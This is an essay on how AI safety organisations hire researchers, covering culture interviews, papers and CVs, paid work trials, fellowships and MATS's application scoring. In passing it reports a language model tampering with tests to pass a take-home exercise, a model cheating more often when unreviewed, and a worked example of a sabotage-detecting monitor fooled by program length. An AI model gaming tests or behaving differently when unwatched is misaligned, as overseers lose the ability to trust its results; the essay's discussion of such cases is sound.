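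Managers can't easily supervise an alignment researcher's motives, because they see only a few of the many small choices the researcher makes, such as which odd result to follow up and when to stop looking for problems. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is dangerous may keep looking after a clean result, while one who mainly wants a publication, or wants the model released on time, has less reason to.

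At the price in Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). A safety researcher there might one day have to recommend delaying a model when the delay would cost them and their colleagues a lot of money. The question about worthless stock is a crude test of how they would behave, but the situation is realistic. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

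Shared purpose may also help a company attract and keep people. Amodei has written that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and Fore reports that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Huxiu reports that 80% of Anthropic employees stay at least two years, a higher share than at its AI rivals, and that engineers are eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures don't show that the culture interview works, because people also stay at companies whose shares are rising fast, and nobody knows how long the rejected candidates would have stayed.

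The argument from research also doesn't cover everyone the interview screens. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation, which found that Anthropic gave early recruits a culture interview even for back-office jobs. Anthropic's 2025 advertisement for a recruiter to hire finance and legal staff listed "screening out candidates who don't align with our values" among the duties. A payroll specialist's work is much easier to check than a researcher's, so the company needs a different reason to screen payroll staff, perhaps that every employee influences its culture.

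### Rehearsed answers

Candidates can easily guess the right answer to the question about the stock going to zero. An anonymous writer on Blind, quoted by Mills, reported telling the interviewer that they would not be happy to see that happen and wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Nobody can check the story, but anyone who reads it before an interview knows what to say. Interviewers who ask a question like this may therefore reject candidates who admit to mixed motives and pass those who hide them.

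Coaching adds to the problem. Applicants who pay for private preparation spend $4,600 on average, and The Decoder reports that current OpenAI and Anthropic employees anonymously run some of it. Aline Lerner, who founded the preparation company Interviewing.io, gave the example of spending a few thousand dollars to get a salary that is $200,000 higher. Much of this coaching is for technical rounds, where practice may produce some real skill, but practising sincerity doesn't make an applicant more sincere.

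Rehearsal could make the interview much less informative. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates care deeply about AI risk, and all of them pass. If 6 of the other 60 also pass by faking concern, 87% of those who pass care deeply. If rehearsal lets 30 of the 60 pass, the share falls to 57%, not far above the 40% that the employer would get by skipping the interview.

Answers about what someone has done are probably harder to fake than answers about what they would do. A candidate can claim they would accept any loss in a hypothetical crash, but a story about refusing to sign off on a bad result includes dates, colleagues and consequences that the employer can check with a referee. This is a good reason to ask persistent follow-up questions, even though candidates find them uncomfortable. Asking about past actions works less well for recent graduates, who may never have had a job in which doing the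 right thing required a sacrifice.

Candidates may also commit themselves to things because they want the job. Ivan Vendrov, who joined Anthropic in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked whether he would pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had. He wasn't sure whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. By November he had lost much of his motivation and doubted that the company's alignment research would work for more powerful systems. He was writing from memory about one junior job, but his case shows that someone can go through the whole hiring process in good faith and still find within weeks that they disagree with the organization's plan.

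### Dissent and other views of AI risk

An employer that wants both shared beliefs and independent thinking has to decide which beliefs are open to question. If Huxiu's account is right, Anthropic candidates have much more room to disagree about methods than about the problem, because they can score well by criticizing the company's strategy but will struggle if they think fraud, surveillance or biased decisions matter more than the loss of human control.

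The Washington Post article quoted by Slashdot reports that people inside Anthropic treat several beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees, some of whom spoke only anonymously. They also saw a screenshot of a text message in which an Anthropic hiring manager told a rejected candidate that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview. The message may well have been a joke meant to console the candidate, so it is poor evidence of how the company chooses people.

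Vendrov's memories are more mixed. When someone remarked at lunch that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk, a teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The teammate had been hired anyway. Vendrov also found the leadership very responsive to criticism.

Hiring people who all hold the same beliefs is particularly risky for a team that interprets ambiguous experiments. In the example above, a model cheated in 2% of runs with review and 9% without it. Researchers who already expect models to deceive them may report deception without considering other explanations. A sceptical colleague is more likely to ask whether the note merely reminded the model of the rule, but an interview that requires agreement about AI risk might have screened that person out.

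Veto power makes mistakes in either direction serious. Interviewers who ask different questions will apply different standards, and one unfavourable impression can outweigh several hours of good technical work. Rejected candidates can't easily learn from the rejection, since Anthropic gives no feedback on interviews and normally asks people to wait 12 months before reapplying.

An employer could keep much of the benefit by scoring candidates' concern about AI safety separately from their agreement with the team's views. It could ask candidates what they have given up for something they thought important. It could then ask for the best argument against their own view of AI risk and score that answer on its reasoning, whatever their view. A candidate who takes safety seriously but expects AGI in 40 years would score well on both questions. The team could then decide openly whether the disagreement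 about timelines matters for the job.

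## How much weight do papers, projects and degrees carry?

A work test or an interview covers a few hours, but a published project may have taken someone months. Past work is therefore an employer's best evidence, short of a trial, of how a candidate handles the slow parts of research. But the employer sees only the finished product and often can't tell who made it.

### What finished work shows

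*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, a 2023 post by the founder of Apollo Research, compares two imaginary applicants for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both have a decent background and good ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. The founder, whose organization tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, thinks this makes a huge difference to an employer, even though the two applicants share about five years of education. The code shows what the applicant can do, finishing and writing up the project suggests endurance, and applying afterwards suggests that the applicant enjoyed the work.

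How much a reviewer can infer depends on the kind of work. A reviewer can judge from a paper whether the question was worth asking and whether the experiments support the answer. A code repository shows how someone organizes a program, and its record of changes may show how they developed it. A blog post usually has one author, so it is good evidence of how that person reasons and writes, but it may not show whether they can run an experiment. A replication, which repeats someone else's experiment, is the easiest to check because the reviewer can compare the results with the published ones. It reveals little about research taste, since someone else chose the question.

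Failed attempts rarely appear in papers, projects or degrees. Suppose a candidate tests 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and counts a result as a success if chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The probability that at least one change appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the candidate writes up only that one, readers see a promising method but don't learn about the other 19 attempts. A reviewer can ask how many changes the candidate tried and whether the effect appeared again in a second run.

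Finished work also doesn't show how much help the author had. Yong, who co-wrote the interview guide for safety candidates, thinks the weekly meetings with mentors were the most useful part of the Astra Fellowship, and that with only money for computing, the result would most likely have been published "work that doesn't matter". Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship since early 2025 have published work from it. When most fellows publish, a paper does little to distinguish them, and its quality may owe a lot to the mentor who suggested the question.

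### Who did what on a joint paper?

*Subliminal Learning* (2025) came out of that fellowship. The researchers gave one AI model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it became fond of owls too. Anthropic credits the paper to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. This credit is more informative than most author lists because it separates fellows from mentors, but it doesn't show who had the idea or who designed the checks.

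Suppose one of the authors applies for a research job. An interviewer could ask these questions:

| Question | What a closely involved author could probably say |
|---|---|
| Who suggested the experiment, and what did the first version look like? | Who it was, even if it was a mentor, and what was wrong with the first version |
| How did you make sure the numbers contained no reference to owls? | Which filters the team tried and what might still have got through |
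| Why did you also test a second model built on a different base model? | What each possible result would have implied about how the trait spreads |
| Which experiments did you leave out of the paper? | Some dead ends, and why the team gave up on them |
| What would you do with three more months? | An experiment aimed at a weakness in the paper |

The last question is close to one that Yong and Joseph tell candidates to expect. Anyone who reads the paper carefully could prepare for the second and third, so the first and fourth are better for finding out whether the candidate took part in the research. "I don't know, a colleague handled that" is a good answer to some of them. It is more worrying if a candidate claims to have done everything on a paper with several authors, and the interviewer can check that claim with a co-author.

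These questions can also favour someone far down the author list. A reviewer who looks only for first-author papers would miss such a candidate. For example, if the third author designed the test with a different base model and the first author mainly ran the code, the third author may be the better hire for a job that involves starting new projects.

### One candidate's job search

*Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026) describes looking for work near the end of a computer science PhD at Brown University. In autumn 2025, Yong applied for jobs in AI safety and in multilingual AI. Most of the resulting opportunities were in multilingual AI or post-training (the later stages of training a model), because few of Yong's papers were about core safety topics. Yong turned down the offers, postponed graduation to 2027 and joined the Astra Fellowship to move into safety.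 Yong began a second search around mid-May 2026 and received attractive offers before mid-June.

Yong was surprised that only one or two papers really mattered. This makes sense if interviewers want to discuss work close to their own. It also fits the Apollo founder's view that employers mainly ask whether a candidate has already done good work very similar to the job.

This is one person's experience, and Yong saw only part of the process. Candidates learn which papers interviewers ask about, but not why they were invited to interview. Yong's other publications may have helped secure the invitations. The fellowship also gave Yong new skills and contacts, so the quick second search doesn't show how much the papers contributed.

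### How reviewers read a CV

Google DeepMind's safety team reads an applicant's CV and two-paragraph note on fit and motivation before speaking to them. Farquhar and Shah accept bullet points in the note and warn that the reader is a real person who is "made sad by jargon and empty phrases". They also ask applicants to highlight the parts of the CV that match what the team wants. Research experience isn't always necessary, since some of the team's roles depend more on engineering.

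The note probably helps applicants with unusual backgrounds most. Someone who spends a couple of minutes on a compiler engineer's CV may not see its connection with alignment, which two honest paragraphs can explain. A note can't do much for an applicant with little to show, and it also favors people who already know which facts about themselves will impress a safety team.

CVs are a noisy way to choose people, even when the reader is careful. In the original version of the post, Apollo's founder told applicants that a rejection without an interview meant "You clearly aren't there yet". A commenter named Neel, who selects fellows for MATS, objected that CV screening is very noisy and that reviewers easily give too much weight to credentials. The founder changed "clearly aren't" to "might not be". Some of the noise comes from how well applicants present the important facts. Neel gives his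 applicants a 10-hour task, learns far more from it than from their CVs, and accepts many people whose CVs look mediocre.

### Do employers require a PhD?

Anthropic's requirements vary by role. An Anthropic advertisement for safety researchers that was online in January 2026 required no formal education credentials, though it listed experience writing research papers as a plus. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, the fellowship requires no PhD, publications or machine-learning experience, only strong Python programming and an interest in Anthropic's mission. But Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, an advertisement aimed at philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts, requires at least a PhD or equivalent research experience.

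The table adds the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement, and two jobs at other employers.

| Opening | Degree | Other experience |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research scientist | PhD, or several years of research experience | Leading or senior part in machine-learning projects |
| Google DeepMind, safety research engineer | Bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience | Three years in software, machine-learning engineering or research |
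| Anthropic, safety researcher | None required | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience; papers a plus |
| Anthropic Fellows | None required | Strong Python; no papers or machine-learning experience needed |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellow | PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience | Regular use of Claude and Claude Code |
| Anthropic Residency | None stated | Leadership of ambitious technical work; no machine-learning background needed |

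None of these employers strictly requires a PhD, but the openings are not equally accessible. The Residency, whose applications closed on 22 November 2026, is for people such as professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior rank at technology companies). Anthropic says that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often do this well already. It notes that many of its own senior researchers started out in physics, mathematics, neuroscience or software. The company expects research taste to carry over from one field to another. That seems plausible, but physicists developed their taste by seeing which physics projects worked, so they may need time to develop equally good instincts about AI.

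Entry programmes tend to be more open than jobs. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded or free programmes for people outside the usual hiring channels and finds that most require neither a PhD nor earlier machine-learning publications. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by someone who joined a 2026 group run by OpenAI's safety team after applying with no machine-learning experience on their CV. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and a programme without formal requirements may still choose mostly people with PhDs. Readers could check this if programmes published the share of PhD holders among both their applicants and the people they accept.

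### Skill or past access?

Critics object that credentials reflect access as well as ability. A doctorate from a famous university shows that its holder can do research, but also that they got a place and could live on a student's income for years. The problem is worse in machine learning because experiments need expensive chips. Two equally able students may have very different publication lists if only one of their laboratories can afford to train large models. A job at a leading AI company also gives people access to unreleased models and expert colleagues, so some of what they achieve there would have been impossible elsewhere.

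People with long careers in other fields also struggle to get their experience recognized. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law and policy found entering AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. But the article is mostly about jobs outside research and attributes part of the difficulty to the nature of the field.

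Credentials contain useful information. A university has watched a PhD student for years, so an employer that favours PhDs relies on a much longer assessment than it could run itself, including that assessment's mistakes. Suppose ten employers each use an independent test that wrongly rejects a suitable person half the time. The chance that all ten reject that person is about one in a thousand. If all ten instead look for the same famous names on a CV, someone who lacks those names may fail ten times for the same reason.

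The Apollo founder is less worried. After being turned down for several safety jobs in 2022, the founder often learned who had been hired and agreed that they were a better fit. This is some evidence that final decisions are sensible, but it can't show whether CV screens work, because applicants rejected at that stage never reach the final rounds, where they could be compared with the person hired.

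### The case for a cheap filter

Employers reply that they have to filter somehow. If 3,000 people apply for a job, reading each CV for two minutes takes 100 hours. Arcadia Impact gave 50 applicants a four-hour work test at $200 each. Giving the same test to all 3,000 would cost $600,000 and take 12,000 hours of applicants' time.

Even a poor filter is better than choosing at random. Suppose the employer can test only 300 of the 3,000 applicants. A lottery would keep, on average, three of the 30 who would do the job best. If CV scores and job performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.1, choosing the top 300 by CV would keep four or five of those 30. With a correlation of 0.3, it would keep about nine and still reject about 21.

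Employers with thousands of applicants need a filter, but they shouldn't conclude that the people it removed were weak. They could reserve some of the 300 places for applicants with unusual backgrounds, or fill a few by lottery and see how those people do on the work test. If the people chosen by lottery do as well as the rest, the CV screen is adding very little.

A few short questions or an automatically marked coding screen would be less biased than credentials towards people with privileged backgrounds, but applicants can now use an AI system to complete both. A degree awarded in 2020 is much harder to fake. Employers may therefore go back to relying on credentials just when many have stopped formally requiring them.

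### Has AI made portfolios less informative?

Lambros (2026) argues in *I place the world's top software engineers* that AI has made hiring noisier and that the gap between how candidates look on paper and in person is wider than ever. Lambros has interviewed more than 10,000 job seekers, but also runs a company that finds engineers for employers, and so benefits when employers stop trusting CVs.

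Academics who work on mathematical proofs have the same problem. Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* describes young researchers who wonder whether to join a gold rush of AI-written proofs and don't know how a hiring committee would value a proof the applicant didn't come up with. Senior colleagues are just as unsure how to define excellent research. Huiberts recommends a practice already common in Europe, in which applicants attach three papers they are proud of and the committee judges those instead of counting publications. German and Dutch research funders also limit how many papers they consider.

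Limiting applicants to three papers removes the reward for producing many, which matters more as AI makes papers easier to write. The limit would also suit alignment employers if Yong is right that only one or two papers matter. But it is practical only for a shortlist. Reading three papers from each of 3,000 applicants, at 15 minutes a paper, would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The limit also doesn't help employers tell whether the applicant or an AI system had the ideas.

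AI weakens some of the Apollo founder's inferences more than others. In 2023, a finished project with tidy code and a clear report was decent evidence of endurance, because it took weeks of dull work. A coding agent can now do much of that work in a day or two, so employers can learn very little from polish. Good results are also less reassuring now. Anthropic found that a language model had tampered with the tests in some of the record-breaking solutions people submitted to its old take-home test.

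A project can still show whether an applicant chose a question worth answering and noticed when a result was too good to be true. AI agents may even make portfolios fairer, since people without a laboratory or skilled collaborators can now carry out ideas that once required both. Reviewers could ask applicants for a page of notes on each project, listing what they tried, what the AI system did and which of its mistakes they caught. An AI system could invent these notes, but applicants would have to defend them in an interview.

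## Why do some organizations pay candidates for a trial before deciding?

In a work trial, the employer watches the candidate do the research, so it doesn't have to work out afterwards who had the ideas or how many attempts failed. Trials at safety organizations have lasted from two days to three months. They cost more per candidate than any other stage of hiring.

### What the extra days show

Suppose a candidate spends a week measuring how well one AI model, the monitor, spots sabotage in programs that another model wrote. By the end of the first afternoon, the monitor has caught 97 of 100 sabotaged programs. A four-hour test would end there, and the candidate would probably get a good mark.

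On the second day, the candidate notices that nearly all the sabotaged programs are longer than the honest ones. They match the lengths and rerun the experiment, and now the monitor catches only 61. The supervisor asks how often it flags honest programs. The candidate checks and finds it flags 40 of 100, so it is not much better than guessing.

The supervisor has now seen whether the candidate distrusts a good result, how they respond to criticism, and whether they keep working after a disappointment. The candidate also has to decide how to spend the remaining days. They could try to improve the monitor or check whether published studies made the same mistake about length.

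Employers may need evidence from trials more as AI takes over routine work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. By August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. In a trial, a supervisor can see which parts of an agent's output a candidate checks and which errors the candidate misses. Agents may also make short trials more informative, because a candidate who can run ten experiments in a week has to make more decisions than one who can run two.

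A paid trial also helps candidates learn whether the job suits them. Ivan Vendrov lost much of his motivation soon after joining Anthropic, and a few weeks of trial work might have warned both him and the company.

### Setting up a trial

An employer can give every candidate the same project, which makes their results easy to compare, or a piece of the team's current work, which is more realistic and may be useful in itself. With current work, though, one candidate may get an easy problem and another a hopeless one. Either kind of project has to be small enough to produce a result in the time available, which rules out many of the questions alignment researchers care about most.

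Real work may also be confidential, and an employer may not want to show unreleased models to someone who could soon be working for a competitor. Anthropic's fellows, who spend four months with the company's researchers, mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, according to Anthropic's advertisement for the programme. A team running a short trial could do the same, or it could ask the candidate to extend an experiment the team has already published. The supervisor would then know which problems to expect, though only some candidates would have read the paper.

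Supervisors need to give enough help to keep the project moving without making the decisions themselves. They also need to give feedback partway through so they can see how the candidate uses it. This takes up senior researchers' time, the scarcest resource at many safety organizations.

Few safety organizations describe their trials in much detail. Generally Intelligent, an AI company outside the alignment field, gives more in *Our technical hiring process* (2023). During the trial project, candidates also have interviews, including one that examines their CV closely and one in which they question the company. Afterwards, the team discusses the candidate and tries to reply within one business day. It then spends three to five days talking to references, and it has sometimes decided against an offer at that point. References can add to what the team learned from the trial, since a former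 manager may have worked with the candidate for years.

### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

Open Philanthropy ran an unusually long trial when it hired research analysts in 2018. It invited 17 people, and 12 started in September. It gave them a salary and health insurance, and helped those from elsewhere with moving and housing. Anyone who didn't get an offer at the end received three months of severance.

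Muehlhauser describes a trial made up of work projects, seminars, group discussions, a forecasting workshop and a few social outings. Nearly everyone did the same large project, evaluating the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme, which let the hiring team compare people directly. Each person also did at least one project chosen to suit the kind of research they seemed best at, which gave them a chance to show their strengths.

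Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12. It had already decided to hire a fifth person without a trial, based on the earlier remote tests.

In most cases, the Open Philanthropy team couldn't tell who would be a good fit until roughly two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that even an improved process could give a good answer for most people in much less than four to six weeks. One reason was that much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy too. For example, it wanted analysts to evaluate how well its past grants had done, but was still working out how to do that.

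This caused trouble for the candidates. The organization had few guides or training materials, and no finished examples for much of the work, so candidates were unsure how it would judge them and their projects. They also told the organization that the programme was more stressful than it had realized. Although the team had tried to make the tasks concrete and relevant, some were frustrating and revealed little.

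Unclear standards make a trial less pleasant and less informative. If nobody has explained what a good evaluation looks like, the candidate who does best may be the one who guesses what the supervisor wants. That skill has some use in a job, but it isn't the same as being good at research, and a new employee would normally have months to learn how the organization likes things done.

The trial was also expensive. Twelve people for three months is 36 months of salary, and severance for the eight who didn't get jobs would add 24 more. Open Philanthropy therefore spent about five years' worth of analyst pay to hire four people, although it also got some useful work. Muehlhauser expected Open Philanthropy would not run another trial on this scale soon, and would instead try out far fewer people, with a programme designed for each.

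He doesn't report how the four performed later. Even if he had, nobody could compare them with the eight who left.

### How much does length help?

A supervisor who watches someone for one day may catch them on a bad one. Suppose the supervisor rates each day's work, and let ρ be the reliability of a single day's rating, meaning the correlation between the same people's ratings on two different days. If the supervisor averages the ratings from k days, the reliability of the average is

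kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It follows from the same reasoning as the earlier formula for lengthening a work test, with days in place of tasks.

If one day has a reliability of 0.2, five days have 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and twenty days have 4/4.8, or about 0.83. The 0.2 is invented to show how the formula works.

The formula also assumes that luck on one day is independent of luck on the next. This is false when someone works on a single project. A candidate who gets a badly organized dataset on Monday will still be struggling with it on Friday, and one whose topic happens to match their PhD will look good all week.

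Suppose, again with invented shares, that a fifth of the variance in one day's ratings comes from the person, a fifth from how well the project suits them, and the rest from luck that changes daily. The table compares the reliability of the average rating under both assumptions.

| Length of trial | Every day independent | All days on one project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 days | 0.33 | 0.29 |
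| 5 days | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 20 days | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 60 days | 0.94 | 0.49 |

In the last column, reliability can't exceed 0.5 however long the trial lasts, because more days on one project don't remove the luck of which project the candidate gets. Dividing 20 days among four unrelated projects would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.71. But a five-day project won't show how someone handles three weeks without progress. A long trial with one main project and a couple of smaller ones, like Open Philanthropy's, is a sensible compromise.

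Open Philanthropy took longer to reach a judgement than the middle column indicates. It probably helps to think of the first few weeks as training, when a candidate's work is better evidence of what they already know than of how they will do the job.

Longer trials also don't remove a supervisor's own biases. A supervisor who is too easily impressed by confident people will keep overrating them however long the trial lasts, so adding a second supervisor would help more than extending the trial by a week.

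### Two days or two weeks?

METR's in-person trials typically last about two days, and METR pays for travel and lodging. Two days is too short to judge persistence, but METR may also have results from earlier tests and interviews.

FAR.AI has shortened its usual trial. *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, an advertisement from when it had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, lists a trial of one to two weeks. Its current advertisements for ordinary research engineers and scientists list up to one week, though the senior engineering job still has the longer trial. The extra time seems reasonable if senior staff work more independently, since independence takes longer to assess. But it is awkward for candidates, because senior people often find it hardest to get two weeks away from their jobs.

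Employers use the word "trial" for different things. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists a "Skills Assessment/Work Trial" as the fourth stage in *Our Hiring Process*, but this is a paid task of 5 to 10 hours that staff mark anonymously. This field more often calls that a work test. Candidates should ask how long a "trial" lasts and whether they will work with anyone.

Other safety organizations don't mention a trial. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* lists a half-hour call, a take-home of 2 to 2.5 hours, typically three one-hour interviews, and a final hour with the leadership. The total is about seven hours, less than half of a two-day trial. Its founder wrote in 2023 that companies usually judge someone from only a CV and 3 to 10 hours of interviews, which is "not a lot of time". Apollo presumably thinks the extra information isn't worth the cost of a trial. Redwood Research's careers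 page gives no trial terms and directs people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra.

Short trials are probably worth paying for, based on a rough calculation. Among three finalists, the best will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations better than one picked at random. If ratings from a one-week trial correlate at 0.6 with later performance, which is an optimistic guess, hiring the top-rated finalist gains about 0.5 standard deviations over picking at random. By Schmidt and Hunter's figure for professional jobs, that gain is worth about 24% of an average worker's output each year. Paying all three finalists for a week costs about 6% of one year's salary, and the trials also take up supervisors' time.

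The true gain is smaller, because the employer already has some idea which finalist is best and finalists differ less than applicants do. Even a third of the gain would probably cover the cost within a year. But a two-week trial only helps the employer choose among the people who reach it, so it can't help if a CV screen has already rejected the best applicant.

### Fellowships as long trials

Some organizations observe candidates for months by running a temporary research programme and hiring from it. Most of the team at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, first came as visiting researchers, typically for 10 weeks. ARC says this lets both sides check the fit. It will also consider people for permanent jobs directly, but the requirements are significantly higher. ARC works mainly on theory, where a good idea may take weeks to appear. The 10-week visit is close in length to the two months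 that Open Philanthropy needed.

Anthropic has changed the length of its fellowship several times. It planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people over six months, according to its announcement. A later version lasted about two months and could continue for four more depending on progress, according to Anthropic's advertisement for someone to run it. Fellows now stay for four months, with a possible extension. The two-month version was an efficient trial because Anthropic could make a first judgement after two months and spend the remaining money on people it was still interested in.

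The table compares four programmes. The job figures come from the organizations that run them.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Help with visas | What happened to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6 to 12 months more | $1,250 a week, plus housing or help with it | J-1 sponsorship | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027 | $8,400 a month | Supports J-1 and F-1 visas | Over 80% of the first group have full-time AI safety jobs |
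| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US | None | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | $350,000 to $500,000 a year, pro rata | — | — |

The MATS figure is from *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, which counts 446 fellows over four years. Larkin gives the current pay and visa terms. The Astra details are from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

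Only the Anthropic Fellows figure shows how often a single employer hires the people it has observed. MATS and Astra place people with mentors from many organizations, so their graduates may be hired by an employer that never saw them work. The mentor then has to tell the new employer what they thought. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, 21 of 123 respondents said a reference from their mentor had helped their careers, while 32 named better skills and 30 a stronger CV. The respondents chose whether to take part and were probably more successful than average.

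*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil et al., 2024), an earlier survey, reports that 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. But only 72 people answered, 46% of the alumni of the first four MATS programmes. The true share with a job or internship could therefore be anywhere from about 22%, if no non-respondents had one, to about 76%, if they all did. Independent research is also a very different outcome from a job, since no employer has had to decide that the person is worth a salary.

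In an advertisement from early 2026, Anthropic reported that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. By November, it reported that over 35% had joined. Both figures can be right, since some people turn down offers and the figures cover different groups. The pilot was very small, so a few people could have changed the early percentage a lot.

High job rates don't show that watching people for months improves hiring, because people who pass such a selective process would often have found good jobs anyway. Larkin cites an estimate that the Anthropic programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. To find out what the four months add, Anthropic could compare how former fellows and researchers hired through interviews later perform. It could also check whether mentors' ratings after one month predicted who got offers. If so, the other three months added little to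 the hiring decision, though they might still be good training.

A fellowship also gives a slightly misleading picture of the job, because an employee may get less help than a fellow. Fellows have a mentor who suggests projects and meets them regularly, and Astra's fellows have a research manager too. MATS's interviewees had this problem in mind when they complained that three months is often too short to identify people who can work independently.

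### Who can't take a trial?

An employed candidate can usually do METR's two-day trial by taking leave. A week is harder, and some employment contracts forbid paid work for anyone else. Most people would have to resign to do a trial of three or four months. Open Philanthropy hired one in three of the people in its trial. The rest received a generous six months of income in total, including severance, but those who had resigned no longer had their old jobs.

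Five of the 17 people Open Philanthropy invited to the trial didn't take part. One of them may be the person it hired directly, and Muehlhauser doesn't explain the others. The withdrawal rate of under 1% covers all applicants, most of whom never had to decide whether to move house for a temporary job, so the rate may have been higher among those invited to the trial.

The pay also suits some people better than others. MATS pays $1,250 a week, equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing. That is attractive to a student but a large pay cut for an experienced engineer with children. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. That shows how much they valued the programme, but the survey didn't include people who couldn't afford to come.

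A few alumni described other drawbacks. One thought that leaving to do unrelated research had slightly harmed their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another suspected they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Many of those asked about harm reported none or praised the programme.

Visa rules can exclude candidates from paid trials regardless of their finances. Many work visas only allow work for the sponsoring employer, so a paid trial elsewhere may be illegal, and METR warns that visa rules can prevent it from paying. Anthropic sponsors visas for many employees but not for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the US, Britain or Canada. A researcher in India could therefore be hired directly but couldn't take the easier route of proving themselves in a fellowship first. Anthropic's fellowship for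 philosophers, lawyers and other experts also requires existing permission to work in the US.

This affects many good candidates. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, roughly 40% of applicants said they would need a visa to work in the US, as did 30% of the 58 with the best test results. Open Philanthropy found these visas fairly hard to get then, though it had made substantial progress by the time Muehlhauser wrote. Astra's support for J-1 and F-1 visas helps, but the F-1 is for students, who also need their university's approval.

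Some employers offer ways around these problems. FAR.AI tells applicants who aren't available for a trial that it may be able to test their fit differently, but doesn't say how. For its Residency, Anthropic asks applicants how long they would like to stay, tries to arrange flexible start dates, and allows some remote work, especially on shorter placements. The program's predecessor, advertised in *Resident*, was less flexible, with placements of 6 to 12 months. Muehlhauser doubted that Open Philanthropy could judge most late-stage candidates in much less than six weeks, which a professor could fit into a summer.

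An alternative to a trial is fair only if the employer doesn't hold the missing trial against the candidate. That is difficult because the employer knows less about that person, and a cautious employer will tend to prefer the finalist it has watched for a week. ARC openly sets a higher standard for people who skip the visit. An employer could reduce the gap by letting a candidate spread the same project over several weekends, with the same supervisor and total hours. If a candidate can't do that either, the employer could talk at length to a manager who has watched them work for years.

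## Do application scores predict how new safety researchers perform?

The most detailed public data on this question come from an anonymous analysis of applications to MATS, a fellowship for new alignment researchers. Its overview, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May. The analysis appears on a website separate from MATS's own, and MATS doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed or corrected it.

The pages are probably genuine, because they use "ours" for MATS's scoring system and contain figures that an outsider couldn't easily get. Their totals also match the 120 fellows and 100 mentors in MATS's public *Summer 2026*. The 120 offers went to 5.5% of about 2,200 applicants, which is within the 4–7% that MATS quotes in its advice to applicants.

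The pages also mention a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did much of the work. That might explain why some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them. The tables are safer to rely on because they are closer to the data.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

In most earlier rounds, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS centralized the early stages. An AI model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. AI models then scored the remaining applications against written guides. Roughly the top 600 applicants for experimental research advanced on their scores. Others advanced by different routes, and 791 applicants reached the mentors in all. The mentors ranked the people they wanted. MATS made about 120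 offers across all research areas and waitlisted about 63 more people.

The score for experimental research, which MATS calls the composite, runs from 0 to 4:

C = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

T = 0.50M + 0.30E + 0.20Q

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering (M), software engineering (E) and mathematics (Q). MATS first multiplies R by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want, by 0.85 if it is adjacent, and by 0.60 if it is distant.

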